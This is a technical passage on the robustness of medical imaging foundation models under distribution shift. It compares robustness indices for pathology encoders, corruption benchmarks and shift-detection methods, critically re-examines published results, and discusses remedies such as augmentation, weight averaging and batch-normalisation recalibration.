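To summarise this in one number, de Jong and colleagues proposed the robustness index. For every tile, they find the 50 nearest neighbours by cosine distance and count how many show the same cancer and how many come from the same centre. Summed over all tiles, the index is

$$R = \frac{\text{neighbours with the same cancer}}{\text{neighbours from the same centre}}.$$

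A value above 1 means that neighbours share a cancer type more often than they share a centre. Virchow2 scored 1.2 and was the only model above 1. UNI2-h and Virchow scored 0.93, UNI 0.88, Phikon 0.84 and Phikon-v2 0.74, so Phikon-v2 was less robust than the older Phikon.

De Jong and colleagues write that the index would go to infinity for an encoder that ignored the centre completely. This seems wrong, because with five equally common centres, a fifth of the neighbours would still share the tile's centre by chance, and the index would reach only about 5.

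A later benchmark, PathoROB, has an index with the same name but a different formula. It covers 28 biological classes and 34 medical centres, according to *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* (2026). Grisi, van der Laak and Litjens (2026), in *A distributional robustness margin for pathology foundation models*, describe the calculation. It ignores other tiles from the same slide, finds the nearest neighbours of each remaining tile, and sorts them by whether they share its biological class and its centre. Neighbours that share both or neither say nothing about which matters more, so PathoROB discards them. The index is the share of the rest that have the same class but a different centre:

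$$RI = \frac{SO}{SO + OS},$$

where $SO$ counts neighbours with the same class and another centre, and $OS$ counts those with another class and the same centre.

Suppose a tile has 50 neighbours, of which 20 share both its cancer and its centre, 10 share only the cancer and 20 share only the centre. The original index is 30/40, or 0.75, while PathoROB's is 10/30, or 0.33. A score of 0.8 is poor on the original index but good on PathoROB's, so scores from the two indices are not comparable. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the 20 models in PathoROB's own evaluation scored from 0.463 to 0.877, and that models with more training data tended to score higher.

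Grisi and colleagues found a weakness in PathoROB's index when they used it on Camelyon, a set of 20,400 lymph node tiles, with and without breast cancer, from two centres. The benchmark's procedure for choosing the number of neighbours gave 11. For most tiles, each of the 11 neighbours shared either both the tile's class and its centre or neither, so only 10% to 46% of the tiles, depending on the encoder, counted towards the score.

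They proposed a margin that gives every tile a score. For each tile, it takes the mean distance $d_{SO}$ to the five nearest tiles with the same class but another centre, and the mean distance $d_{OS}$ to the five nearest with another class but the same centre:

$$M = \frac{d_{OS} - d_{SO}}{d_{OS} + d_{SO}}.$$

If the distances are 0.3 and 0.2, the margin is 0.2. A negative margin means that a different kind of tissue from the same hospital looks more similar than the same kind of tissue from the other hospital. The table gives results on Camelyon for eight of the 20 pathology encoders tested and for DINOv2, which was trained on photographs. The accuracies come from nearest-neighbour classifiers, and guessing would give 50% on both tasks.

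| Encoder | Cancer accuracy (%) | Centre accuracy (%) | PathoROB index | Median margin | Tiles with margin of 0 or less (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virchow2 | 98.8 | 95.7 | 0.81 | 0.20 | 12.9 |
| GenBio-PathFM | 98.3 | 92.7 | 0.84 | 0.19 | 9.2 |
| H0-mini | 96.9 | 92.6 | 0.74 | 0.17 | 18.0 |
| H-optimus-0 | 98.2 | 96.5 | 0.66 | 0.05 | 31.5 |
| UNI2-h | 98.6 | 98.6 | 0.52 | 0.04 | 37.0 |
| UNI | 98.2 | 99.9 | 0.11 | −0.03 | 65.1 |
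| Phikon-v2 | 95.4 | 99.9 | 0.02 | −0.21 | 93.2 |
| Hibou-L | 97.1 | 100.0 | 0.01 | −0.44 | 99.3 |
| DINOv2 (ViT-B) | 91.9 | 91.2 | 0.56 | 0.05 | 34.5 |

All the pathology encoders recognise cancer well, so a hospital that compared them only on cancer recognition would miss how much they differ. Centre accuracy is a much better guide to these differences, and its rank correlation with the median margin was −0.94 across the 20 encoders. Even Virchow2 has a margin of zero or less on about one tile in eight.

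The ranking was similar on PathoROB's other datasets. The main exception was Midnight-12k, which ranked seventh on Camelyon but first on the TCGA tiles and on a set of oesophageal tissue. It was trained only on TCGA, which may explain part of its success on the TCGA tiles, though other encoders trained on TCGA had no such advantage.

### A small encoder and one trained on photographs

H0-mini, an encoder with 86 million parameters, was trained to imitate the 1.1-billion-parameter H-optimus-0, a method called distillation. Grisi and colleagues report that H0-mini's developers tested its robustness to stains and scanners and found that distillation can improve it. The Camelyon results are consistent with this. H0-mini's median margin is 0.17, against 0.05 for H-optimus-0, though its accuracy on cancer is 1.3 points lower. The margin did not improve among the worst tenth of tiles, where it averaged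 −0.16 for H0-mini and −0.15 for H-optimus-0.

Besides the differences between hospitals, DINOv2 is subject to a further shift, because tissue slides from every hospital differ from the photographs it was pretrained on. *Foundation Models in Medical Imaging* (2025), a review of more than 150 studies, reports that models trained on natural images often struggle in medicine because the textures and structures are so different. On Camelyon, DINOv2 does recognise cancer less accurately than any of the 20 pathology encoders.

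Yet DINOv2's median margin is higher than those of 11 of them, and it is also the worst at recognising the centre. Pretraining on tissue seems to teach an encoder to recognise both diseases and laboratories. This makes sense because self-supervised training rewards an encoder for capturing any pattern that recurs in the images, and a laboratory's shade of purple recurs in every slide it makes. However, this result comes from only one version of DINOv2 on one dataset, and a good margin is of little use if the encoder misses more cancers.

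### Is the stain or the scanner to blame?

Medical centres differ in their patients as well as their equipment, so the results so far don't isolate acquisition shift. The PLISM dataset isolates it better. Its creators stained slices from the same block of 46 human tissue types in 13 ways and scanned each on seven scanners, giving 91 whole-slide images. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) used it to test seven pathology encoders. Each encoder received a tile and had to pick, from 256 candidates, the one showing the same spot on another version of the slide.

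Before fine-tuning, the encoders found the right tile 75% to 98% of the time when only the scanner changed, and 56% to 83% when the stain changed. This suggests that stains alter embeddings more than scanners do, but the test exaggerates the difference. A laboratory can scan the same slice seven times but needs a new slice for each new stain, and neighbouring slices don't contain exactly the same cells.

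Scanner differences can also affect a model's probabilities more than its ranking of patients. The same paper cites a study that scanned the same slides on several devices. AUROC was similar across scanners, but calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies, varied. A hospital that treats every patient above a fixed probability could treat different patients after buying a new scanner.

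### When does a hospital's signature cause mistakes?

When an encoder records which hospital an image came from, that signature can mislead the head if it correlates with the diagnosis. In TCGA, for example, each site code stands for one institution and one type of cancer, so a head can classify cancer types well by recognising the site. If cancer is equally common in the head's training data from each hospital, the signature doesn't help to predict cancer and the head can learn to ignore it.

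Grisi and colleagues repeated a PathoROB experiment that varies how strongly diagnosis is linked to centre. They trained linear probes on sets of the same size, ranging from sets in which diagnosis and centre were unrelated to sets in which one determined the other. In the most extreme Camelyon set, all the cancer tiles come from one centre and all the normal tiles from the other. They then tested the probes on balanced data from the same centres.

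Encoders with higher median margins lost less accuracy as the connection strengthened, with rank correlations of 0.88 to 0.93 on the three datasets. The correlations were weaker, at 0.64 to 0.85, on centres absent from the probes' training data, probably because those results also depend on how different the new centres are. So whether an encoder is safe can depend on which hospital's training data is used.

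De Jong and colleagues doubt that anyone can remove the hospital signature from the embeddings afterwards without introducing bias. Hospitals treat different patients, so the parts of an embedding that identify the hospital probably also contain some real medical information.

*Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* tested seven AI models on soft tissue tumours in controlled staining and scanning experiments. UNI-v2, Virchow and TITAN were fairly robust, especially when the training set included a few slides with varied stains. This doesn't contradict the centre results, because an embedding can encode a stain without the head using it.

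### Why several shifts arrive together

Moving a model to a new hospital usually changes several things at once. In a hypothetical example from Castro and colleagues, a research team develops a brain tumour model with a 3-tesla scanner and mostly older patients, and a hospital then uses it on ordinary patients with a 1.5-tesla scanner. Image quality and brain sizes differ, and some types of tumour are more common. *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* (2022) describes a real case, in which the training and test sets of skin images came from different countries and differed in cameras, patients, disease rates and season.

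How researchers select data can also cause shifts. Doctors biopsy only moles that look suspicious, so a dataset of biopsied moles contains too many cancers and too few ordinary moles. Teams also often discard blurred or noisy scans before training. A hospital's everyday scans will then be worse than the training scans, even if both come from the same equipment model.

Mixed shifts are hard to separate using only a model's outputs. In the earlier example, the detector raised an alarm for 26% of patients at the clinic and 14% at the screening centre. Suppose the alarm rate at a single hospital falls from 26% to 14%. The disease may have become rarer. But the rate would also be 14% if 20% of patients were still ill and a new scanner had lowered the detector's sensitivity to 30%, with correct alarms for 6% of all patients and false alarms for 8%. The hospital might then welcome the fall even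 though the detector was missing 140 of every 200 ill patients.

### Can software identify which shift has occurred?

*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that identifies the type of shift by comparing embeddings as well as model outputs. The method examines a batch of several hundred new images, so it can find a pattern that no single image would show. It needs no labels for the new images, and reports prevalence shift, covariate shift or both.

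The method starts with two comparisons between the new images and a reference set from the data used to validate the model. One compares the probabilities that the model gives to each class. The other compares embeddings with the maximum mean discrepancy, which in simplified form is

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \bar\kappa_{\text{ref,ref}} + \bar\kappa_{\text{new,new}} - 2\,\bar\kappa_{\text{ref,new}},$$

where $\bar\kappa$ is the average similarity between pairs of embeddings. If images are as similar across the two sets as within them, the result is about 0. If the average similarity is 0.6 within each set and 0.5 between them, it is 0.2.

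When either comparison shows a difference, the software estimates the new prevalence from the model's answers, resamples the reference set to match it, and compares the embeddings again. If the embeddings no longer differ, the cause was prevalence shift. If they still differ, there is a covariate shift, and the software checks the model's answers again. If the answers differed before resampling but no longer do, it reports both kinds of shift. Otherwise, it reports covariate shift alone.

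Roschewitz and colleagues tested two ways of detecting shifts, comparing answers and comparing embeddings, on chest X-rays, mammograms and photographs of the retina. They created the shifts by changing the mix of images, such as the share from each scanner. Neither method was enough by itself. With 250 mammogram exams, comparing answers detected only 25% of the scanner shifts, while comparing embeddings from trained encoders detected at least 80%. Comparing answers worked better for prevalence shifts, of which embeddings detected fewer than half on average.

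With 500 new images, the full method correctly identified 85% of prevalence shifts and 89% of acquisition shifts. With 1,000 images, it correctly identified 85% of mixed shifts. That rate ranged from 100% on retinal images with acquisition and prevalence shifts to 75% on one set of X-rays with gender and prevalence shifts. An encoder trained on ImageNet photographs without labels detected scanner changes in X-rays and mammograms as well as encoders trained on those kinds of image, and sometimes better.

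These are good results, but nothing else had changed in the tests of prevalence shift, which makes prevalence easier to estimate than in a real hospital. The estimate assumes that each disease still looks the same to the model. If the new scanner lowers sensitivity to 30% and the model answers only yes or no, the software would wrongly estimate that prevalence had fallen to 5%. After resampling, the answers would match, so the software would report a mixed shift when only the scanner had changed. Real models give probabilities, which contain more information and probably prevent some of these mistakes.

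The method also can't distinguish a new scanner from new patients, since it counts both as covariate shift, though hospital records would often show which one changed. Annotation shift is harder to identify because a new grading rule leaves the images unchanged, and Lamaakal and colleagues prove that it can't be detected from unlabelled images. The method can't report a new disease either. If enough patients had the disease to change the embeddings, the method would most likely report a covariate shift, and the hospital might check its scanners needlessly.

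## How do medical foundation models perform on degraded images?

A working scanner can still produce a bad image because patients breathe and move, and because doctors keep the radiation dose low. The resulting artefacts, which are features created by the imaging process rather than the body, often look nothing like the flaws in a bad photograph. Image quality benchmarks mostly use noise, blur and JPEG compression, and Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026) argue in *MedQ-Deg* that these miss medical artefacts such as the effects of motion in MRI.

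### How a scan goes wrong

An MRI scanner records spatial frequencies, which are patterns of stripes from coarse to fine, and a computer adds them up into a picture. The scanner often records one line of frequencies at a time over several minutes. If the patient moves partway through, the lines are recorded with the body in different positions, and the error spreads across the whole picture. In a photograph, a moving hand smears only the area it moves through, because a camera records each part of a scene directly.

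Suppose breathing makes every second line 20% too weak. The lines alternate between 1 and 0.8 of their proper strength, which is 0.9 plus or minus 0.1. If $I(x)$ is the correct image and $L$ is the width of the picture in the affected direction, the computer produces

$$I'(x) = 0.9\,I(x) + 0.1\,I(x - L/2).$$

The second term is a ghost, a faint copy of the patient shifted by half the image. A blur filter can't produce one. The ghost of a bright edge may overlap healthy tissue and look like disease.

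A CT scanner counts the X-ray photons that pass through the body along many lines. If about $N$ photons arrive, the count varies by about $\sqrt{N}$, a relative error of $1/\sqrt{N}$. This error is 1% for 10,000 photons and 2% at a quarter of the dose. Along a path through both hips, perhaps only 100 photons arrive, and the error is 10%. One bad measurement affects every pixel along its path, so low-dose scans can show streaks between dense bones. The Gaussian noise in photographic benchmarks instead adds a separate error of the same typical size to each pixel.

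An air bubble under the cover glass of a pathology slide bends light. It can leave a dark rim and blur the tissue inside it, while the cells next to it stay sharp. The harm depends mostly on which cells the bubble covers.

### Corruptions chosen for each kind of image

Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2024) built *MedMNIST-C*, a medical counterpart to ImageNet-C, from 12 datasets covering nine kinds of imaging, or modalities. They reviewed the literature on artefacts for each dataset and chose matching corruptions, at five severities. All the datasets get JPEG compression and pixelation, and the table shows the other corruptions for some of the datasets.

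| Images | Other corruptions |
|---|---|
| Pathology slides, blood cells | Defocus, motion blur, brightness, contrast, colour saturation, stain deposits, air bubbles |
| Chest X-rays, abdominal CT | Four kinds of noise, Gaussian blur, brightness, contrast, gamma correction |
| Skin lesions | Four kinds of noise, three kinds of blur, brightness, contrast, black corners, characters from the camera's display |
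| Retinal OCT (cross-sections made with light) | Speckle noise, defocus, motion blur, lower contrast |
| Breast ultrasound | Speckle noise, motion blur, brightness, lower contrast |

This list of corruptions suits medical images better than ImageNet-C's, but the simulation is still fairly crude. The software alters finished images, so it adds CT noise to pixels rather than to photon counts and does not produce streak artifacts. The benchmark also includes no MRI scans.

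Di Salvo and colleagues tested networks pretrained on ImageNet rather than medical foundation models. On degraded images, accuracy averaged over classes and datasets fell from 78.9% to 72.0% for a vision transformer and from 75.4% to 56.2% for a ResNet-50.

The corruptions also served as training data for a smaller ResNet. Its average AUROC on corrupted images rose by 9.2 points when training included all the corruptions in the test, but by only 4.0 points when training left out the category being tested, such as blur. RandAugment, a generic method that alters images without medical knowledge, raised it by 3.9 points. Training on the corruptions was therefore much better than RandAugment only when it included the category being tested.

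### Models with little accuracy to lose

*On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models* (Imam, Marew and Yaqub, 2025) tests CLIP and three related medical models, MedCLIP, BioMedCLIP and UniMedCLIP. Its benchmark, MediMeta-C, applies seven corruptions at five severities to five kinds of medical image. The corruptions are photographic: Gaussian and impulse noise, motion and zoom blur, brightness, contrast and pixelation. The paper reports the same seven for MedMNIST-C, leaving out that benchmark's bubbles and stain deposits.

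The fifth model, RobustMedCLIP, is their own. They started with BioMedCLIP and tuned its image encoder on clean images by low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each large weight matrix $W$ unchanged and adds the product of two thin ones:

$$W' = W + AB.$$

A 768 by 768 matrix $W$ has 589,824 values, while $A$ and $B$ at rank 16 have 24,576 combined. In total, about 1% of the model's parameters were trained. The paper calls the tuning "few-shot", but the tuning used 10% of each training set, or about 1,200 blood cell images and 9,200 OCT images.

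The table shows accuracy in percent on clean images and, after the arrow, the average over corruptions.

| MediMeta-C images | CLIP | BioMedCLIP | RobustMedCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells, 8 classes | 17.8 → 18.4 | 8.6 → 8.3 | 80.1 → 42.7 |
| Breast, 2 classes | 41.1 → 42.2 | 46.9 → 48.6 | 60.7 → 60.6 |
| Chest X-ray, 3 classes | 37.5 → 37.0 | 37.5 → 38.0 | 60.9 → 50.8 |
| Retinal photographs, 2 classes | 78.3 → 78.8 | 20.9 → 21.0 | 79.4 → 71.6 |
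| Retinal OCT, 4 classes | 24.3 → 24.9 | 20.7 → 22.1 | 67.7 → 48.2 |

Imam and colleagues conclude that existing models degrade severely under corruption. The untuned models in the table hardly degrade on these images, though, because most of them were no better than guessing before corruption. The loss is clearer on MedMNIST-C's chest X-rays, where MedCLIP fell from 80.1% to 53.4%.

Some of the apparent robustness probably comes from models giving every image the same answer. UniMedCLIP scores exactly 39.57% on the breast images, both clean and under each of the seven corruptions. Always giving the other answer would score 60.43%, and RobustMedCLIP stays within about a point of that throughout, a difference that a few images would explain. By the same reasoning, always choosing the more common class on the retinal photographs would score 79.1%, which is close to CLIP's score. Imam and colleagues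 suggest that anatomical context protects models on these photographs, but a model that gave every image the same answer would look just as robust.

That leaves blood cells, chest X-rays and OCT as the informative tests. Tuning helped on all three, where RobustMedCLIP's mean corruption error was 69 to 78, relative to 100 for CLIP. But on blood cells it lost nearly half its accuracy under corruption, and impulse noise reduced its accuracy to 19.1%. Tuning seems to have improved the model's performance on the task more than its robustness. Increasing the share of training images used for tuning from 7% to 10% raised accuracy on clean blood cell images from 73.3% to 80.1%, while accuracy on corrupted ones fell from 44.8% to 42.7%.

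### Forty perturbations at matched severity

In *MedFM-Robust*, Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026) assembled a wider set of 40 perturbations across eight modalities. Twelve are generic, including rotation, scaling, noise and blur. The other 28 imitate medical artefacts, such as streaks from metal in CT, ghosting in MRI, acoustic shadows in ultrasound and stain variation in pathology.

To make the severities comparable, they used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures $x$ and $y$ in small windows. Without the small constants that keep it stable, it is

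$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{2\mu_x\mu_y}{\mu_x^2 + \mu_y^2} \cdot \frac{2\sigma_{xy}}{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2},$$

where $\mu$ is average brightness, $\sigma^2$ is variance and $\sigma_{xy}$ is covariance. Identical pictures score 1. Severity 1 means a score of 0.90 to 0.98 and severity 5 a score of 0.50 to 0.59, and software searches for the setting that lands in each band. Some perturbations never reach the worst one.

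Two degradations with the same SSIM can harm a diagnosis by different amounts. Halving the contrast within a window, with its average unchanged, gives an SSIM of 2(0.5)/(1 + 0.25), or 0.8. Adding random noise with half the variance of the tissue gives 2/(2 + 0.5), also 0.8. The loss of contrast is easy to reverse, but the noise can hide a faint lesion. MedQ-Deg avoids this problem because it used three radiologists to mark, for each degradation, the severity at which the diagnostic features are still intact and the severity at which diagnosis becomes difficult but possible.

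### Is LoRA really half as robust?

Cui and colleagues tested two segmentation models, MedSAM and SAM-Med2D, both built on Meta's Segment Anything Model (SAM). They tuned each model in several ways and measured intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the predicted and true regions divided by the total area they cover. Averaged over both models, IoU fell under perturbation by 0.048 with LoRA and by 0.025 with full fine-tuning.

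The table averages the published losses over the five segmentation tasks, which cover skin lesions, bowel polyps, brain tumours and two structures in the eye.

| Model and tuning | Generic perturbations | Medical perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| MedSAM, full | 0.021 | 0.026 |
| MedSAM, LoRA | 0.026 | 0.037 |
| SAM-Med2D, full | 0.021 | 0.020 |
| SAM-Med2D, LoRA | 0.053 | 0.057 |

Most of the difference comes from SAM-Med2D. With MedSAM, LoRA lost less performance than full fine-tuning in six of the ten comparisons, and it would have been slightly more robust overall without the optic disc. LoRA also gave worse results on clean images. On polyps, for example, SAM-Med2D scored 0.628 with LoRA and 0.826 with full fine-tuning. All the methods used the same learning rate, which may not have suited LoRA. The result is a good reason to test a LoRA-tuned model on degraded images, but it doesn't establish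 that LoRA is fragile in general.

Another main finding is that nine of the 15 most damaging perturbations are specific to medicine. This is weak evidence that medical perturbations do more damage than generic ones, because the segmentation tests used only 19 perturbations and the top 15 includes all but four. In the table, medical perturbations did about as much damage on average as generic ones under full fine-tuning, but roughly twice as much on the optic disc and less on brain MRI. A generic benchmark can therefore miss a serious weakness in one kind of image even if it doesn't understate the average loss.

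### Points and percentages

Cui and colleagues also tested five vision-language models, which take images and text and produce text. Three are medical (LLaVA-Med, MedGemma and MedGemma 1.5) and two are general-purpose (Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini). The paper defines its robustness measure as a drop in points but gives several of its main results as relative losses. For the results below, both the point drop and the relative loss can be calculated from the published figures.

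| Model and task | Clean (%) | Degraded (%) | Points lost | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, answering questions | 67.0 | 30.9 | 36.1 | 54% |
| GPT-4o-mini, answering questions | 50.0 | 44 | 6 | 12% |
| MedGemma, locating structures | 65.4 | 22.3 | 43.1 | 66% |
| MedGemma 1.5, locating structures | 69.2 | 29.0 | 40.2 | 58% |

The medical models' loss of "under 20%" on questions is presumably relative too, since they lost fewer than 8 points. MedGemma lost only 3.1.

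The contrast between general-purpose and medical models comes from Gemini alone, since GPT-4o-mini is also general-purpose and held up well. This is too little evidence to conclude that general-purpose models are fragile and medical ones robust. Gemini's collapse was so unlike the other models' results that it could also have a mundane cause, such as refusals or answers in an unexpected format, which the paper doesn't examine. Both general-purpose models have since been superseded, so the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

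Cui and colleagues fine-tuned the medical models with LoRA to locate structures, and they attribute the large losses on this task to the fine-tuning. But no model does the same task well both with and without tuning, so the task itself could be the reason, since drawing an accurate box needs finer detail than choosing from a list of answers. Caption scores fell by less than 7%, but the main measure was word overlap with a reference caption, which can stay high even when a caption loses a medically important word.

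### Confidence on bad images

Liu, Ning and colleagues tested 40 vision-language models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 24,894 question-answer pairs with 18 kinds of degradation. As severity rose, accuracy fell but confidence stayed inappropriately high, which is more dangerous than if confidence had fallen too.

They measured confidence by asking each question repeatedly. If a share $p_i$ of the answers choose option $i$ out of $K$, confidence is

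$$C = 1 + \frac{\sum_i p_i \log p_i}{\log K},$$

which is 1 if the model always gives the same answer and 0 if it spreads its answers evenly. Their "calibration shift" is average confidence minus accuracy, and a positive value counts as overconfidence.

The zero point of this scale is questionable. Suppose a model chooses the right answer seven times in ten and each of three wrong answers once. Its votes match its success rate exactly, but its confidence is 0.32 and its accuracy is 0.70, so it is scored as badly underconfident. Changes in the shift are more informative than its sign. The paper defines an "AI Dunning-Kruger Effect" within a model as a fall in accuracy while the shift stays the same or grows. A model whose accuracy falls by ten points and whose confidence falls by nine would meet this definition, even though the drop in confidence would still alert a doctor to most of the loss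 in accuracy.

### What happened between real hospitals

Nguyen, Pham and colleagues studied real differences between datasets in an earlier paper, *On the Out of Distribution Robustness of Foundation Models* (2023). They trained segmentation models on images from one source and tested them on another, comparing MedSAM with older designs such as U-Net, a standard network for medical segmentation. The table shows IoU in percent for prostate MRI, with BMC as the original source and a ResNet-50 as the U-Net's encoder.

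| Test source | MedSAM trained on BMC | MedSAM trained on the test source | U-Net trained on BMC | U-Net trained on the test source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RUNMC | 85.2 | 83.8 | 63.4 | 77.9 |
| BIDMC | 84.7 | 85.0 | 51.2 | 71.4 |
| HK | 83.4 | 82.4 | 56.1 | 71.3 |

MedSAM trained on BMC images scored 91.4% on BMC's own images and 6 to 8 points lower on images from other sources. The U-Nets and the similar U-Net++ models lost 13 to 43 points, and TransUNet, which adds a transformer, lost 44 to 61. But at each new source, MedSAM trained on BMC did about as well as MedSAM trained on that source, which suggests that its score fell mainly because the test images were harder, not because it was trained elsewhere.

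However, Nguyen and colleagues gave MedSAM a box around the organ, drawn from the correct segmentation with small random offsets, while the U-Nets had to find the organ themselves. An ellipse fills $\pi/4$ of the box around it, so filling in an exact box around an oval prostate would score about 79%. The comparison shows that MedSAM transfers well with a good box, but not how much its pretraining contributed. MedSAM also scored lower than a U-Net on one of the two liver transfers, with 92.2% against 95.6% on a related overlap measure.

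### Does simulated corruption predict performance at a new hospital?

The nearest direct test used driving images. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader et al., 2025) tested many segmentation models trained on Cityscapes, both on ImageNet-C's 15 corruptions at severity 3 and on real photographs taken in bad conditions. Across models, the average score under simulated corruption correlated at 0.759 with the score on the real photographs.

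Individual corruptions were much less dependable. Model performance under simulated snow had a correlation of 0.867 with performance in real snow, but the correlation was only 0.349 between simulated and real fog, and 0.270 between brightness changes and real night. Simulated frost predicted performance in real fog better than simulated fog did, with a correlation of 0.680. Agnihotri and colleagues call synthetic corruptions a reliable proxy for comparing models, which is fair for the average, but a correlation across models doesn't measure how much accuracy any one model will lose.

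A search found no medical study that compared the same models' results under simulated corruption with their results at new hospitals. *Any-to-All MRI Synthesis* (2026) has some of what this comparison needs. It tests a model that generates one type of MRI scan from another, under simulated motion and noise, on one internal and two external datasets. MedFM-Robust and the 2023 study both test MedSAM, but on different tasks and datasets, so their results can't be compared directly.

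Robustness to corruption may predict real-world performance less well in medicine than in driving. Corruption benchmarks degrade the same images, while a new hospital's images can be equally clear but differ in stain, patients or disease rates. For example, a model could handle every blur in MedMNIST-C and still fail on slides from a second hospital because they are stained a deeper pink.

When Nguyen and colleagues varied the training settings on prostate MRI, scores on the original data source correlated only weakly with scores on a new one. They could better predict performance on new sources with a second network, which takes an image and the model's outline and estimates how uncertain each pixel is. Scores on the new sources tended to be lower when the uncertain area was larger. This method needs images from the new hospital, but no labels for them.

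## Does knowing the kind of shift help to choose a remedy?

When a model does badly on new images, its owner can either make a repair that raises its accuracy or stop relying on its answers for some of the images. Repair suits covariate shift, because the correct answer is still among the labels the model can choose from. It doesn't help with semantic shift, such as a disease the model has no label for, where the model can at best abstain until someone adds the label.

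### A thousand scans

In a hypothetical example, a hospital runs 1,000 scans through a classifier. It labels 95% of the 600 clean scans correctly and 80% of the 300 blurred ones. The other 100 show a disease it has no label for. Flagged scans go to a radiologist and count as handled correctly if the classifier would have mislabeled them.

| What the hospital does | Clean | Blurred | Unlabelled disease | Handled correctly |
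|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 570 | 240 | 0 | 81% |
| Raises accuracy on blurred scans to 90% | 570 | 270 | 0 | 84% |
| Flags 80 scans of the new disease and a random half of the blurred scans | 570 | 150 | 80 | 80% |
| Flags only the 80 scans of the new disease | 570 | 240 | 80 | 89% |
| Flags only those 80 and repairs the blurred scans | 570 | 270 | 80 | 92% |

In the third row, the detector often mistakes blur for a new disease. The classifier would have read 120 of the 150 flagged blurred scans correctly, so the false alarms do more harm than the 80 good alarms do good. The harm and good would balance if the detector flagged about 133 blurred scans at random.

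Repairing the blurred scans doesn't help this hospital either. If accuracy on them rises to 90% and the detector still flags half of them, the total stays at 80%, because the classifier gets 15 more of the unflagged scans right but the detector flags 15 fewer mistakes.

One could object that a needless referral isn't a failure, since the radiologist will probably read the scan correctly. If every flagged scan counts as handled correctly, the indiscriminate detector also reaches 92%, but with 230 referrals instead of 80. On that view, telling blur from disease mainly saves the radiologist's time.

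### Training on altered images

The simplest remedy for covariate shift is to train on altered images. Schneider and colleagues list a mean corruption error (mCE) of 76.7 on ImageNet-C for a ResNet-50 with ordinary training. AugMix lowers it to 65.3, and DeepAugment, which distorts images by passing them through a damaged image-processing network, lowers it to 60.4. Using both lowers it to 53.6.

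These methods are meant to help with corruptions they don't imitate, so they can be used without diagnosing the shift, but a more specific diagnosis can still help. In Di Salvo and colleagues' medical tests, training on corruptions helped more than twice as much when it included the category being tested. To get that benefit, an engineer would have needed to know that the problem was blur, because "covariate shift" is too broad a description to show which corruptions to include.

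Liu and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder without labels, using two loss terms. If $f$ is the original encoder, $f'$ the tuned one and $P(x)$ a perturbed copy of picture $x$, the terms are

$$L_1 = -\,\overline{\cos\left(f'(x), f'(P(x))\right)}, \qquad L_2 = -\,\overline{\cos\left(f(x), f'(x)\right)},$$

where the bar means an average over pictures. Training minimises $L_1 + \lambda L_2$. The first term pulls each perturbed picture's embedding towards the clean one. The second holds the clean embedding where the original encoder put it, which prevents the collapse that occurred when they used only the first term.

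They used 20,000 ImageNet photographs, with JPEG compression as the default perturbation.

| Weight $\lambda$ | Average DivergenceRadius | Accuracy on clean images (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 0.084 | 68.4 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 66.6 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 68.0 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 68.3 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that tuning improves robustness without sacrificing usefulness, but they don't report accuracy on compressed pictures after tuning. The gain there is probably small. Before tuning, compression lowered accuracy by 3.3 points. If tuning shrank that loss in proportion to the radius, the loss would be about 2.4 points at $\lambda = 1$. Clean accuracy also fell by 0.4 points, so accuracy on compressed pictures would rise by only about half a point.

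An encoder that ignores blur can also cause problems in medicine. In the earlier example of hidden calcification, when nothing was visible, a blurred scan carried a higher risk than a sharp one. If the encoder gives both scans the same embedding, the head cannot tell them apart.

Robust fine-tuning deals with a related problem, which is that adapting a model to one dataset can make it worse on others. WiSE-FT, a method designed for models such as CLIP, averages the weights before and after fine-tuning:

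$$\theta = (1 - \alpha)\,\theta_{\text{original}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{tuned}}.$$

At $\alpha = 0.5$, every weight lies halfway between its values before and after training on the new data. This is meant to keep most of what the model learned from that data along with its earlier breadth. Like AugMix, the method doesn't require knowing which shift will occur, and it doesn't give the model any new labels.

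### Re-estimating what is normal

Batch normalisation offers a repair that needs no training at all. Schneider and colleagues replaced the means and variances recorded in training with a blend of old and new ones:

$$\bar\mu = (1-w)\,\mu_s + w\,\mu_t, \qquad \bar\sigma^2 = (1-w)\,\sigma_s^2 + w\,\sigma_t^2, \qquad w = \frac{n}{N+n}.$$

Here $s$ marks the training data, $t$ marks the $n$ new images, and $w$ is the weight given to the new values. The old values count as if they came from $N$ images.

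In the earlier fog example, the edge filter's normalised activations had a mean of −1.25 and a standard deviation of 0.5, instead of 0 and 1. With $N = n = 16$, the blend brings them to −0.79 and 0.63, and with $N = 0$ it restores them fully to 0 and 1.

On ImageNet-C, blending in the statistics of a single image lowered the ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 71.4. Using eight images lowered it to 65.0, and using all the images with the same corruption and severity lowered it to 62.2. The method also adds to the benefit of altering training images with AugMix and DeepAugment, lowering mCE from 53.6 to 45.4.

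Recalculating the batch normalization statistics works only if the images in a batch share a shift. When Schneider and colleagues mixed corruptions and severities together, recalculating them reduced the error rate only from 61.1% to 60.9%, because statistics averaged over foggy, noisy and blurred images don't fit any of them well. A hospital with three scanners should therefore probably calculate the statistics for each scanner separately. It can group the images using its records, without a shift detector.

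Most current encoders are vision transformers, which have no such values to replace. Layer normalisation computes

$$\text{LN}(a) = \gamma\,\frac{a - \mu(a)}{\sigma(a)} + \beta$$

for each patch, taking $\mu(a)$ and $\sigma(a)$ from that patch's own activations at the moment of use. They are already up to date, and the network can still fail in fog. What remains to adjust are the learned scale $\gamma$ and shift $\beta$, and adjusting those requires some objective to train on.

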